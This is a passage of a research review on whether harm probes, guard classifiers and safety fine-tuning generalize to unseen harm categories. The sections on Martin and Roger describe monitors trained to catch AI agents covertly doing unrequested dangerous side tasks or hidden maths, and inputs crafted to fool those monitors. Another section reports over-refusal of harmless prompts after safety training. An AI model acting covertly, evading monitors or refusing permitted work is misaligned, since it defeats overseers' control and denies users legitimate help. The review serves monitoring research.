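Llorente-Saguer describes the direction as transferring to three held-out harm benchmarks, but only two of them supply harmful prompts, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. The third, XSTest, contributes only its 250 safe prompts. The mean AUROC for separating harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions was 0.992 on unused AdvBench requests, 0.961 on HarmBench and 0.962 on JailbreakBench. The lowest AUROC for any single model was 0.941.

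The direction transferred well to HarmBench, with some loss. Its AUROC was 0.992 on AdvBench and 0.961 on HarmBench. These correspond to z-scores of 2.41 and 1.76, so by z-score the direction separated HarmBench about 73% as well as AdvBench. Without a probe trained on HarmBench itself, we can't tell whether the direction fits HarmBench less well or HarmBench is harder.

The rate of 0.797 is partly based on AdvBench, which supplied the training requests and 370 of the 670 harmful test prompts. At that rate, the average probe caught about 534 of the 670. If it caught all 370 from AdvBench, it caught 164 of the 300 from unseen benchmarks, or 55%, and if it missed some from AdvBench, it caught more of the others. The rate for unseen benchmarks is therefore at least 55%, and probably below 80%, since AdvBench prompts were easier to detect.

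His baselines also call for caution. A random direction reached an average AUROC of 0.64, and 0.74 on one model. He subtracted any AUROC below 0.5 from 1, so a useless direction would average a little over 0.5, but 0.64 suggests that the harmful and harmless prompts differ along many directions at once. Some of those differences could be in length or style, which stripping the final punctuation does not remove. His baselines don't include a word-count classifier, so it's hard to say how close vocabulary alone could get to 0.982.

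The comparison with XSTest doesn't settle this either. The direction separated HarmBench requests from XSTest's safe prompts, which use alarming vocabulary, with an AUROC of 0.979. But the two sets came from different sources, and differences between those sources could explain the separation. A stricter test would have used XSTest's own unsafe prompts, which share their vocabulary with the safe ones.

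### HarmBench in three studies

HarmBench was unseen in three of these studies, with very different results.

| Study | Harmful training prompts | Harmless training prompts | Models | Result on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llorente-Saguer | 100 from AdvBench | 100 from Alpaca | 12, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters | AUROC 0.961 |
| Fomin | AdvBench and many other attacks | Emails, instructions and other ordinary prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | 43% caught |
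| Wang and colleagues | BeaverTailsEval | Alpaca | 7, with 4 to 72 billion parameters | 10.5% to 30.5% caught |
| Wang and colleagues | ForbiddenQuestions | Alpaca | The same 7 | 0% to 7.5% caught |

The studies disagree partly because they used different measures and different test prompts. Llorente-Saguer used HarmBench's 200 standard requests, whereas Fomin's 400 included contextual ones. The training data also matter. The two studies with the better results both trained on AdvBench, which Fomin found to be close to HarmBench.

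Wang and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, on the last layer's activation at the last token. The probe in the previous section flagged Dolly more often than HarmBench, and this happened on six of the seven models when ForbiddenQuestions was the harmful training set. On Gemma-3-27B, the probe flagged 10% of Dolly and nothing from HarmBench.

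A likely reason is grammar. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca is mostly instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". The harmful requests in AdvBench and much of HarmBench are also instructions, and Dolly includes plain questions, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood. A probe that had learned to associate questions with harm and instructions with harmlessness would produce this pattern. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found in their experiments with cleaned and paraphrased prompts, described earlier, that the probes depended heavily on phrasing.

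They ruled out several simpler explanations. The choice of layer made little difference. Probes on the first layer reached 94% to 98% accuracy on prompts from the training sources but detected 23% to 33% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 32% to 46% for probes on a middle layer. Base models and chat-trained models gave similar results. Logistic regression and a small neural network were no better than the support vector machine at classifying the cleaned prompts as harmless, with accuracies between about 23% and 30%.

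The most informative check was to ask the models directly to classify prompts for safety. Three of the models labelled 96.5% to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts harmful and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly prompts harmless, so they can make the distinction that the probes missed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes fail to use information the models have. It's also possible that this information isn't available at the last token in the same form until the prompt asks for a classification, because the question itself changes the activations. Either way, the low probe scores are weak evidence that models lack a general representation of harm, because the probes learned an easier distinction present in their training sets.

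### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

The probes also used alarming words as a shortcut. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which include one about killing a Python process. Training sets that pair harmful requests with ordinary instructions do not discourage this, because every prompt with an alarming word is harmful.

Tsatsos avoided this by training on some XSTest groups and testing on others, so the source stays constant, unlike in any of the tests above. But most of the eight groups are defined by why a harmless prompt sounds dangerous, such as a homonym, a figure of speech or a fictional setting. Only the groups on discrimination and privacy resemble harm topics, and he reports averages over all eight. His XSTest scores therefore mostly measure transfer between forms of wording.

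The probes did much worse on OR-Bench. A text-only classifier trained on XSTest scored 0.640 there, and its confidence interval overlapped with that of the Llama-3.1-8B probe. OR-Bench may be harder than XSTest for any probe, and a ceiling probe trained on OR-Bench would have helped test this.

At its default cut-off, the probe flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, and 0% to 3% of Alpaca instructions. OR-Bench supplied 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless ones, so the probe made roughly 390 to 530 correct flags and 380 to 550 false alarms. About half of the flagged OR-Bench prompts were therefore harmless. The false-alarm rate rose to between 38% and 68% when Tsatsos applied the same probes to the reasoning models derived from each base model.

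A cut-off that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. The default cut-off caught 59% to 81% of them, which suggests that the XSTest cut-off was very strict. A probe with thousands of weights can separate its own 450 training prompts by an unusually wide margin. If Tsatsos set the cut-off on those same prompts, it would have been too high for any new data, even new data from XSTest. The cut-off did not transfer, but the failure is probably a little smaller than it looks.

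### Class means and optimised boundaries

If trained probes pick up quirks of their sources, a cruder probe might transfer better. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared the two kinds on nine chat-trained models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, holding out each of seven safety benchmarks in turn. The cruder probe projected each layer's activation onto the difference in means, while the trained probe scored it with a logistic regression. For both, a separate small logistic regression combined the scores from all the layers.

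When all seven benchmarks were in training, the optimised boundaries reached an AUROC of 0.954, against 0.911 for the class means. On benchmarks left out of training, the two methods had the same average AUROC.

| Held-out benchmark | Best single layer | Class means, all layers | Optimised boundaries, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.877 | 0.799 |
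| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.906 | 0.900 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.832 | 0.937 | 0.871 |
| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.965 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.933 |
| Mean | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.889 |

The ordinary probe on one well-chosen layer shows the clearest drop. Its AUROC was 0.941 when all the benchmarks were in training, and fell by 0.10 when some were left out.

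Sim and Park also measured the separation between each method's scores for safe and unsafe prompts, relative to the spread within each group. They focused on BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, which they had identified as the hard benchmarks before comparing methods. The optimised boundaries had a separation of 2.80 on the training benchmarks and kept 31% of it on the held-out ones (0.85). The class means had a separation of only 1.06 on the training benchmarks but kept 92% of it (0.95), slightly more than the optimised boundaries had on the held-out benchmarks.

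This probably happens because logistic regression gives large weights to directions in which the training prompts hardly vary, since even a small difference between the groups helps separate them there. If that difference comes from how one dataset's writers phrase things, it won't help on other datasets. The difference in means ignores variance, which makes it more reliable on unseen categories but less accurate on familiar data.

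A simpler detector, which used only each activation's distance from the mean activations of safe and unsafe prompts, gave similar results. Its AUROC on the three hard benchmarks was 0.836 when they were included in training and 0.837 when they were held out, while the AUROC of a detector built on the optimised boundaries fell from 0.881 to 0.825. At a 5% false-positive rate on the held-out benchmarks, the class-mean detector caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts and the boundary-based detector caught 33.8%. Both missed more than 60% of unsafe prompts at a false-positive rate that is already too high for most services.

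The advantage of class means is also uneven. In the table, they score 0.078 higher than the optimised boundaries on ToxicChat and 0.006 higher on PKU-SafeRLHF, but 0.034 lower on BeaverTails. Nearly all of their benefit on the hard benchmarks comes from ToxicChat, which collects real conversations between users and a chatbot. Across all seven benchmarks, class means do better on three and worse on four.

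Fomin found the opposite. He compared logistic regression with a detector that measures distance to each class mean, adjusted for how much the activations vary. When he held out one dataset at a time, logistic regression was 81.8% accurate and the class-mean detector 76.0%. The gaps were largest on two datasets of indirect injections, at 31 and 37 points, and the two methods were close on AdvBench. The variance adjustment may explain why his detector lacked the robustness that Sim and Park report. Alternatively, class means may be robust for plain harmful requests but poor for instructions buried in an email, which the average of harmful activations would represent badly.

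Llorente-Saguer's results fit the first half of Sim and Park's account. On a test set whose harmful prompts came mostly from the training source, his optimised direction caught 79.7% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 70.6% for the plain difference in means. He reports averages on unseen benchmarks only for the optimised direction, so his study can't confirm the second half.

### Separating topic from dataset

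Sim and Park point out that their benchmarks differ in coverage and harm taxonomy as well as in origin. When a probe scores 0.75 on held-out BeaverTails, the test data has new authors, phrasing, labelling rules and perhaps topics, and we can't tell from the score which of these lowered it. The same is true of HarmBench in the other studies. Fomin found more variation within classes of attack than between them, which suggests that a dataset's origin has a large effect.

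Changing the dataset while keeping the topic the same can evidently affect a probe's performance as much as moving to an unseen harm category. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports results for self-harm probes on two corpora, X-Sensitive and SH-Detection. AUROC differed between the corpora by 0.12 to 0.17 across the models, and the researchers suggest that label quality and corpus make-up had a large, systematic effect. This wasn't a transfer test, but the gap is similar to the drop in the toy model, where a probe trained on one category fell from 0.98 to 0.85 on an unseen one.

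Separating the effects of topic and dataset requires a transfer matrix over harm topics, with all the prompts from one source. None of the five probe studies reports one. Llorente-Saguer reports transfer matrices, but their rows and columns are versions of a model. Tsatsos's held-out groups within XSTest keep the source constant and include matched harmless prompts, so the design would work if the groups were harm topics.

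CatQA would be a natural dataset to start with because its 11 categories were written to the same plan. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that the 55 subcategory probes of Shah and colleagues are each highly accurate on held-out data from their own subcategory. Scoring each probe on the other 54 subcategories would test transfer. However, all of the probes took their harmless examples from Alpaca, so a high score on another subcategory could come from the common harmless set, as in the toy model, rather than from a shared harm direction. Matched pairs like the cannabis and tomato prompts of Park and colleagues would remove most of that ambiguity. Each score would still be very noisy with only ten harmful prompts per subcategory, so it would be more reliable to test transfer between the 11 broader categories, which have 50 questions each.

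## Fine-tuned harm classifiers tested on unseen categories

Unlike a probe, a fine-tuned classifier can use a written policy and the language model's existing knowledge of the subject, as well as its own training, to judge an unseen category. *Llama Guard* (2023) gave early evidence that such classifiers can work on unseen categories. Researchers at Meta fine-tuned a language model on data collected under their own risk taxonomy and tested it on OpenAI's moderation dataset. It did about as well as OpenAI's moderation service, which had been trained on similar data, and did better once the prompt included some examples. Martin and Roger cite this work as showing that a classifier trained on several harm criteria generalizes to new ones. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of harm, though, because moderation taxonomies tend to cover many of the same subjects.

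*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) comes closer to a held-out category test. The researchers used WildGuardMix, a public dataset that sorts unsafe prompts by risk topic. They removed some topics from the training data and checked whether their small classifier, LEG, still flagged prompts about them. In three of four cases LEG did about as well as with full training, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2%. Transfer could plausibly fail on copyright because a request for the text of a novel sounds harmless, and the problem is who owns the novel.

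The researchers conclude that LEG learned general signals of unsafe content. That may be right, but the held-out prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so artefacts of that dataset could also explain the result. The per-topic accuracy counts only unsafe prompts, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

### Training on cyber harm and testing on AI agents

Martin and Roger ran a more demanding test on Qwen3 open models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. They used one-token training, which adjusts the model based only on its 1-or-0 answer, without training it to produce an explanation or chain of reasoning.

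A language model wrote the two main training sets, one on chemical harm and one on cyber harm, with about 50,000 conversations each. Each conversation has a user's request and a reply. In the harmful ones the reply complies, so the classifier can learn from both sides of the exchange. The test data are transcripts of AI agents working on coding tasks in ControlArena, a set of simulated work environments. In some transcripts the agent also carries out a dangerous side task that nobody requested, and the classifier has to flag these. Moving from the cyber conversations to these transcripts is a bigger shift than moving between harm categories, because the classifier has to judge what the AI does rather than what a user wants.

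Training on transcripts from two ControlArena environments improved performance on two others. Training only on cyber harm, with no agent transcripts, gave about 75% of that improvement, and training on less similar tasks gave less.

If a single direction shared by all harms were the only factor, training on chemical harm should have helped about as much as training on cyber harm. Part of the difference could come from subject matter, since cyberattacks and coding agents both involve computers. The two training sets also require different judgements. Under the chemical criteria, the classifier must flag any conversation about acquiring, producing or weaponizing the most tightly controlled chemicals, which is largely a question of topic. The cyber criteria allow a penetration test for a client but block the same technique against a stranger, so the classifier has to work out who authorized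 what. ControlArena requires a similar judgement, because the classifier has to look for actions that the user did not request or authorize. Cyber training may therefore have helped because it taught the classifier to judge authorization, and Martin and Roger's comparison can't separate that from a shared representation of harm.

Some of the benefit of classification training is unrelated to harm. One test used reasoning traces from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which a model answers a biology question and sometimes also works covertly on a maths problem. A classifier trained only to judge whether film reviews were positive did surprisingly well at finding the covert maths. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the starting model's very poor calibration on the data. However, the measure depends only on how the scores are ranked, so training on film reviews must have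 improved the ranking too. The model may have learned to compress a judgement into one token. In a preliminary experiment, a model that normally reasons before answering initially scored at or below chance when the researchers made it answer immediately, but it improved after one-token training.

The cyber data were still useful when the researchers had some agent transcripts to train on. They added increasing numbers of cyber conversations to a fixed set of transcripts, each with its own matching question. The 8-billion-parameter model was still improving on the agent transcripts and the covert maths even at 14 cyber examples per transcript. A developer with a small sample of a new harm can apparently gain from a large dataset on a related one.

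The gains also carried over to tasks the model hadn't been trained on. Cyber training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 when the model reasoned before answering. When the model summarized transcripts, cyber training didn't make it mention the side task more often, but did make it more likely to describe the side task as suspicious. Training on the transcripts themselves improved both measures. So the cyber data seem to have changed how the model judged actions it already noticed, but it needed examples from the new domain to notice more actions.

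Adding text designed to fool the classifier to the user's messages in the cyber training data also made the classifier harder to fool when similar text appeared in an AI agent's messages. This improvement depended on the learning rate (the size of each training step). With a well-chosen rate, training without the manipulative text worked nearly as well.

### Overflow and sticking

Martin and Roger also found two ways the trained classifiers went wrong. They call the first overflow. They trained a classifier on cyber data using only a question about cyber harm, then asked the same question about other kinds of harm. The classifier became more confident that chemical harm and misinformation were cyber harm, although the correct answer was no.

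This is good evidence for a broad harm boundary because the training labels fit a cyber-only boundary equally well. Every harmful conversation in the cyber set is about cyber harm, and the harmless ones are about legitimate security work, so "Is this harmful?" and "Is this a cyberattack?" have the same answer on every example. The model still learned something closer to the broad boundary. If it represented chemical and cyber harm with unrelated components, learning to separate attacks from legitimate security work should have had little effect on its answers about nerve agents.

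There are some other explanations, though.

The classifier may have been given a broader question than "cyber harm" suggests. The written criteria tell it to block requests "seeking to harm systems or people", and they include scams, stalking and harassment. A classifier that applies those words literally has some reason to flag a plan to poison someone. Martin and Roger illustrate the overflow test with the narrower question of whether the conversation is a cyberattack, and the flags are clearly mistakes under that question.

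The cyber and chemical conversations also came from the same pipeline, which asked for compliant, step-by-step replies to harmful requests, so a classifier could learn to recognise that kind of reply. A classifier that had become more likely to flag any conversation would also appear to transfer. The test therefore depends on whether flagging increased less for harmless chemistry questions than for harmful ones.

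Another possibility is that the model already had a harm boundary and the training only taught it to ignore the question. The question was the same for all the cyber examples, so the model could answer correctly without it.

The other failure, sticking, supports this last idea. The researchers took a classifier trained on harm and asked it whether the user was French, using conversations much like those in training. The model had answered correctly before the training, but afterwards it kept answering yes for the harmful conversations. Sticking didn't appear on the agent transcripts, which Martin and Roger attribute to how different they look from the cyber conversations. The classifier seems to answer the new question when the data are unfamiliar and fall back on the old rule when they are familiar. That is a problem for a company that wants to apply a new policy to the traffic it already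 monitors.

Rewording the classification question left performance unchanged, and so did asking for "yes" or "no" instead of 1 or 0. A classifier that ignored the question entirely would pass the same check, so this result does not by itself establish Martin and Roger's interpretation that the model became better at the task rather than at one particular prompt.

Both failures largely went away when the researchers trained the classifier further on ordinary instructions, so the model had evidently kept its ability to tell a cyberattack from a chemical weapon. Performance on the original classification task dropped slightly. The researchers used 200,000 instruction examples and had each Qwen3 model write its own answers, so that the extra training wouldn't also teach it a new style.

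The order of training matters because a classification example contributes one token to the training signal, while an instruction example contributes about 4,000. The 3,000 classification examples therefore contribute 3,000 tokens, compared with 800 million from the instruction examples. If the two kinds are shuffled together, the instructions overwhelm the classification signal. Doing all the classification training first preserved most of the benefit, particularly in the largest model. Multiplying the weight of each classification token by 125 also preserved most of it.

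### Harmful examples from the wrong category

A more direct remedy for overflow is to train on harmful content for which the correct answer is no. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shieldstral* with a 3-billion-parameter classifier that also answers in one token. They had a language model rewrite safe texts to violate one category but not a closely related "sibling" category, and write a question about each category. Each rewritten text appears twice in training, with the answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, so the classifier can't get both right without using the question. These pairs account for about 4.4 million of the 54.1 million training examples.

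The test works the same way. For each category, the classifier gets one text that matches the question and one from the sibling category. Both texts are harmful, so detecting harm in general doesn't help the classifier tell them apart. For example, the question may ask about deliberate physical harm, and the text that should get a "no" describes a kidnapping. Some people would count kidnapping as deliberate physical harm, so a few of the errors may come from the labels.

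The results are F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of flagged texts that match, with recall, the share of matching texts that the classifier flags. Shieldstral scored 91.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%, but it has 20 billion parameters and reasons at length before it answers.

Calvi and colleagues also compared versions of the classifier on a separate validation set. From the published scores, we can work out that about 63% of its texts matched their question, and use that share to estimate how many sibling texts each version wrongly flagged.

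| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sibling texts wrongly flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety data only | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 8% |
| Public data and generated pairs | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% | about half |
| Merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 13% |

A classifier that accepted every text would score an F1 of about 77% on this set. That makes it hard to take at face value the rise from 61.1% to 84.4%, which Calvi and colleagues present as a large gain in generalization to unseen policies. The version trained on public data was cautious and usually correct when it accepted a text. Training on the generated pairs made it catch nearly all the matching texts, but it also accepted about half of the sibling texts. This looks a lot like overflow, even though the training data included millions of counterexamples.

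The merged model fixed most of this. It blends the weights of the two versions with those of an ordinary chat model, which makes up a tenth of the mix. The cautious version trained on public data seems to have caused most of the drop in false alarms, since merging the chat model with only the second version left precision at 75.9%.

Shieldstral's test also mostly covers new definitions of familiar harms rather than entirely new harms. The researchers designed the test taxonomy separately, with different names and boundaries, and none of its narrow categories exactly matches one from training. But 10 of its 12 broad classes have a loose counterpart in the training taxonomy.

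### Specialist classifiers

Another response to the problem is to use several specialized classifiers instead of one. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, argue that different threats need different decision boundaries, which interfere with each other when one model learns them all. Their benchmark, GuardZoo, combines 32,460 examples from nine safety datasets under a taxonomy of 15 harm categories. Three language models labelled every example, and human annotators settled the 12,327 on which the models disagreed. About 35% of the unsafe examples belong to more than one category.

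Their system, RouteGuard, has a router that reads each conversation and passes it to one or more of five specialists, or to none if it looks safe. The researchers trained each specialist to answer "none" to harmful content from other domains, using counterexamples that the cyber classifier's training data lacked.

RouteGuard's best version had an average F1 of 71.0% across the 15 categories, only slightly above the 70.5% of the best single model fine-tuned on the same data. The specialists and single models differ more within individual domains. The next table gives their F1 for naming the right categories in each domain, for models of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

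| Domain | Specialist, 0.6B | Single model, 0.6B | Specialist, 8B | Single model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4% | 80.6% | 93.6% | 83.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7% | 80.6% | 83.7% | 81.4% |
| Physical harm | 78.6% | 73.1% | 80.3% | 78.3% |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5% | 82.6% | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| Social risks | 70.7% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 74.2% |

Specialists have a clear advantage on agent safety, which covers things like an AI agent deleting emails without permission. One would expect this category to be the easiest for a specialist, because transcripts full of tool calls look very different from chat messages. In other categories the gaps are a few points, and sometimes the single model does better. Some of the gain might come from combining several models rather than from specializing. With the smallest router, a system of five all-purpose models had a slightly higher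 average category F1 than RouteGuard, though RouteGuard did better with a larger router.

These results don't contradict a broad harm boundary, because Mo and colleagues measured category F1 only on unsafe examples. That task requires identifying the kind of harm, which we wouldn't expect a single shared direction to do. When the same single models only had to distinguish safe from unsafe examples, the best reached an F1 of 91.4%. A classifier could use a common signal to detect harm and category-specific signals to identify its kind, as we would expect from a mixture of a shared direction and residuals.

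GuardZoo tests generalization by holding out two data sources, not harm categories. On the new sources, the unsafe-content F1 of Qwen3Guard-8B, a fine-tuned single model, fell from 91.3% to 36.9%. RouteGuard-8B, built from the same model family, scored 66.3%. A single Llama Guard 3 model scored 66.1%, so changing the starting model helped about as much as adding specialists, and the result is not strong evidence for routing.

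RouteGuard is more useful when a developer has labels for a new kind of threat. Fine-tuning a single model on successive new domains damaged its performance on the old ones. With RouteGuard, the researchers could train one new specialist, leave the others unchanged, and update the router on a fifth of the data. This reduces the training needed to add a domain, but somebody still has to collect labelled examples of it.

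In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences between categories. They tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples derived from over 150 safety policies in eight fields, such as finance, law and social media. The safe examples keep the subject of the unsafe ones but reverse the intent. Under Instagram's rules, the models' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Although the first Llama Guard did well on OpenAI's data, it scored 0.62 on cybersecurity and 0.12 on law.

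Across four versions of Llama Guard, the F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, while the F1 for hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth. If a general notion of harm were enough to detect misinformation, its F1 would probably have started higher.

Kang's team didn't control what each guard model was trained on, so a model may have done poorly on a category it had seen in training. They also scored final verdicts instead of rankings, because several commercial services don't reveal a score. On social media, the models averaged 0.701 precision and 0.479 recall, so they missed many harmful cases but raised relatively few false alarms. This could mean that they ranked content reasonably well but their cut-off was too high for the new topic, or that they didn't recognise the harm.

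### Adding a category through the prompt

A developer can also describe the new category in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, with labelled examples in the prompt. The starting categories were spam text messages and negative film reviews, both labelled harmful, and the new category was toxic comments. With enough spam and film-review examples in the prompt, the model blocked over 98% of the toxic comments with no toxic examples. When the prompt contained few other examples, adding one or two toxic ones helped noticeably, and a written definition also helped.

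The model had almost certainly learned to treat toxic comments as harmful long before the experiment. An unfavourable film review has little in common with an insult, so the reviews mostly showed the model which task to perform rather than teaching it what toxicity is.

The 98% counts only toxic comments, so it leaves out false alarms, where the results are less encouraging. When Zhang and colleagues mixed all three kinds of harm in one prompt, the model caught about as much harmful text as it did with a separate prompt for each, but it flagged many more harmless texts. Its best F1 was 0.918, against an average of 0.967 with separate prompts. Adding definitions and examples of each category to the prompt raised it to 0.934. Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the model learning a broader notion of harm from varied examples, much as in the overflow experiments.

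They also tested the reverse case, in which a user wants to allow toxic comments. One or two toxic comments relabelled as harmless were enough when the prompt contained few other examples. As the researchers added more spam and film reviews, the model moved back towards blocking toxic comments, even though none of the added examples was toxic. Four or more relabelled comments worked reliably, and with eight plus an explicit definition, the model let through about 99% of toxic comments even alongside 128 other examples.

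## Safety fine-tuning on a few harm categories

Unlike a classifier, which only has to recognise harm, a safety fine-tune has to change how the model responds to it. Del Pinal and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to refuse one kind of harmful request also refuses others. They call this effect "emergent alignment", by analogy with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general.

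### Training on harassment or illegal acts

Del Pinal and colleagues started with Mistral-7B, an open model without safety training, and trained it to follow ordinary instructions. The resulting helpful-only model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of harmful requests. They then trained 12 safer versions of this model, four on a broad mix of harms, four on harassment only and four on illegal acts only.

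The four versions in each group differed in their "constitution", the ten written principles used to rewrite the answers. Under the consequentialist constitution, the AI should judge actions by their results, and under the deontological one, by duties and prohibitions. Under the virtue-ethics constitution, it should show good character and judgement, and under the subordinate one, it should take its goals from humans. All four usually lead to a refusal, but for different reasons. When a user asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the consequentialist answer warned about lost trust in the team, and the deontological answer appealed to the co-worker's dignity.

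The held-out category was chemical and biological harm for the harassment models and misinformation for the illegal-acts models. The researchers chose the categories in each pair to be as different in subject as possible. Two language models then checked 700 candidate training prompts for each pair. They flagged two harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and the researchers removed both. They found no misinformation among the illegal-acts prompts.

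The test consisted of 240 HarmBench requests. Each model answered every request five times, and another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. On the held-out categories, the helpful-only model gave harmful answers 97.6% of the time for chemical and biological harm and 90.7% for misinformation. The table shows the rates after safety training.

| Constitution | Chemical and biological, broad training | Chemical and biological, harassment only | Misinformation, broad training | Misinformation, illegal acts only |
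|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8.6% | 44.3% | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 10.5% | 44.3% | 24.1% | 28.9% |
| Consequentialist | 13.8% | 31.9% | 5.2% | 24.4% |
| Deontological | 7.6% | 36.7% | 3.0% | 15.2% |

Every narrow model improved greatly on the category missing from its training, but none did as well as the broadly trained model with the same constitution. Averaged over the constitutions, harassment training achieved about two-thirds of the reduction from broad training on chemical and biological harm, and illegal-acts training achieved 86% of the reduction from broad training on misinformation. The broad models may not show the largest possible reduction, because only some of their 500 safety examples concerned the category being tested. A model trained on 500 examples of chemical harm might do better than any of them.

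Even the worst narrow model, the subordinate model trained on harassment, cut the rate of harmful answers on the whole benchmark by 56 percentage points, to 35.8%. The broad models gave harmful answers 4.4% to 15.8% of the time.

The results for the other categories allow a small transfer matrix, which the probe studies lack. Each number below is the average rate of harmful answers over the four constitutions.

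| Test category | Helpful-only model | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| General harm | 96% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Illegal activities | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 10% | 39% | 9% |

Harassment training helped much less with cybercrime and chemical harm than with harassment itself. Requests in those two categories are for technical instructions and have little in common with insults or threats. So some of what the models learned seems specific to the subject, though a large part carries over.

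Most of the illegal-acts column isn't a held-out test, though its results look more uniform. The researchers screened the illegal-acts training prompts only for misinformation, so some may have involved drugs or weapons. One of the chemical and biological prompts in their test data is about where to buy party drugs and would fit just as well under illegal acts. The 9% in the bottom row may therefore come from training on similar requests.

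Prompt source is less of a worry here than in many probe studies because the training prompts came from a separate red-teaming collection rather than HarmBench.

The researchers left out the benchmark's copyright category because even their broad models did badly on it. They suspect that the training prompts contained too few good copyright examples. If so, copyright is another category to which safety training barely transferred, and excluding it makes their headline rates somewhat too favourable. LEG, the small classifier described earlier, also did worst on copyright when its training lacked that topic. However, Del Pinal and colleagues report that larger models with full safety training did badly on these items too, so the items themselves may be part of the problem.

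### Refusals of harmless requests

Del Pinal and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless prompts, and a model that had become more reluctant to answer anything would also produce fewer harmful answers. Their judge counted any answer that didn't help with the harmful request as safe, whether the model had refused, dodged the question or written something muddled.

Safety training often makes models refuse too much. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to refuse harmful requests. Before training, it answered 91.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, such as how to kill a Python process. After training on safety data alone, it answered 41.6%. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples to the roughly 3,000 safety examples raised this to 80.8%.

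*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) gives even clearer evidence that a higher share of refusals in the training data increases over-refusal. When refusals made up 30% of the fine-tuning data for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model refused 61% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 3%. Safety examples made up half of Del Pinal and colleagues' training data. The comparison is loose because GPT-3.5 Turbo learned a single stock refusal, while their models learned to give reasons and often suggest an alternative. Still, some of the apparent transfer could easily be over-refusal.

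Blanket refusal can't explain all of the transfer, because the harassment models still gave harmful answers to 39% of the chemical and biological requests, and most of the models gave clear answers to questions about ethics. A habit of refusing whatever sounds nasty is harder to rule out, because it would affect hostile requests most and dry technical ones least, which is roughly the pattern in the harassment column. Testing the models on harmless requests matched in subject to each HarmBench category would help separate this habit from a real grasp of harm.

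### The persona account

Del Pinal and colleagues favour a different explanation, the persona selection model. On this hypothesis, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its initial training on text, and later training mostly brings out one of them. Training the model to refuse to help with harassment would bring out a character who also wouldn't help with a chemical weapon. Refusals could therefore transfer between the categories even if the requests did not share a harm direction.

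To look for such characters, the researchers asked each model whether it endorsed 360 statements, most typical of one of three ethical theories and the rest about deferring to authority. The helpful-only model agreed with 63% of the deontological statements and 61% of the utilitarian ones. After harassment-only training, the deontological model agreed with 96% of the deontological statements and 35% of the utilitarian ones, while the consequentialist model agreed with 32% and 84%. The researchers conclude that even narrow training brings out a specific ethical character and not just a generic good assistant.

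The other two constitutions gave weaker evidence. The helpful-only model already agreed with 93% of the virtue-ethics statements, so training had little room to increase agreement. The broadly trained subordinate model agreed with only 33% of the statements about deferring to authority, while the helpful-only model agreed with 57%. The subordinate model hedged on many questions and rarely disagreed outright with any kind of statement.

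These results show that the reasoning in the training answers carried over to questions about ethics in general. They are less informative about why the models refused requests from unseen categories. The training answers include explicit reasons, such as duties and inviolable dignity in the deontological refusals, and a model could learn to repeat this language without it affecting which requests the model refuses.

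If the character were responsible for the refusals, we might expect the models whose ethical views moved furthest in the intended direction to transfer best. The researchers measured this movement as the change in a model's agreement with its own theory minus the average change for the other three kinds of statement. After harassment training, the consequentialist and deontological models scored about 45 and 44 points, compared with 9 for virtue ethics and 8 for subordinate, and they also gave fewer harmful answers about chemical and biological harm. After illegal-acts training, however, the virtue-ethics model had the lowest score, about −3, and the best result on misinformation. With only four models in each comparison, the evidence for a link between score and transfer is weak.

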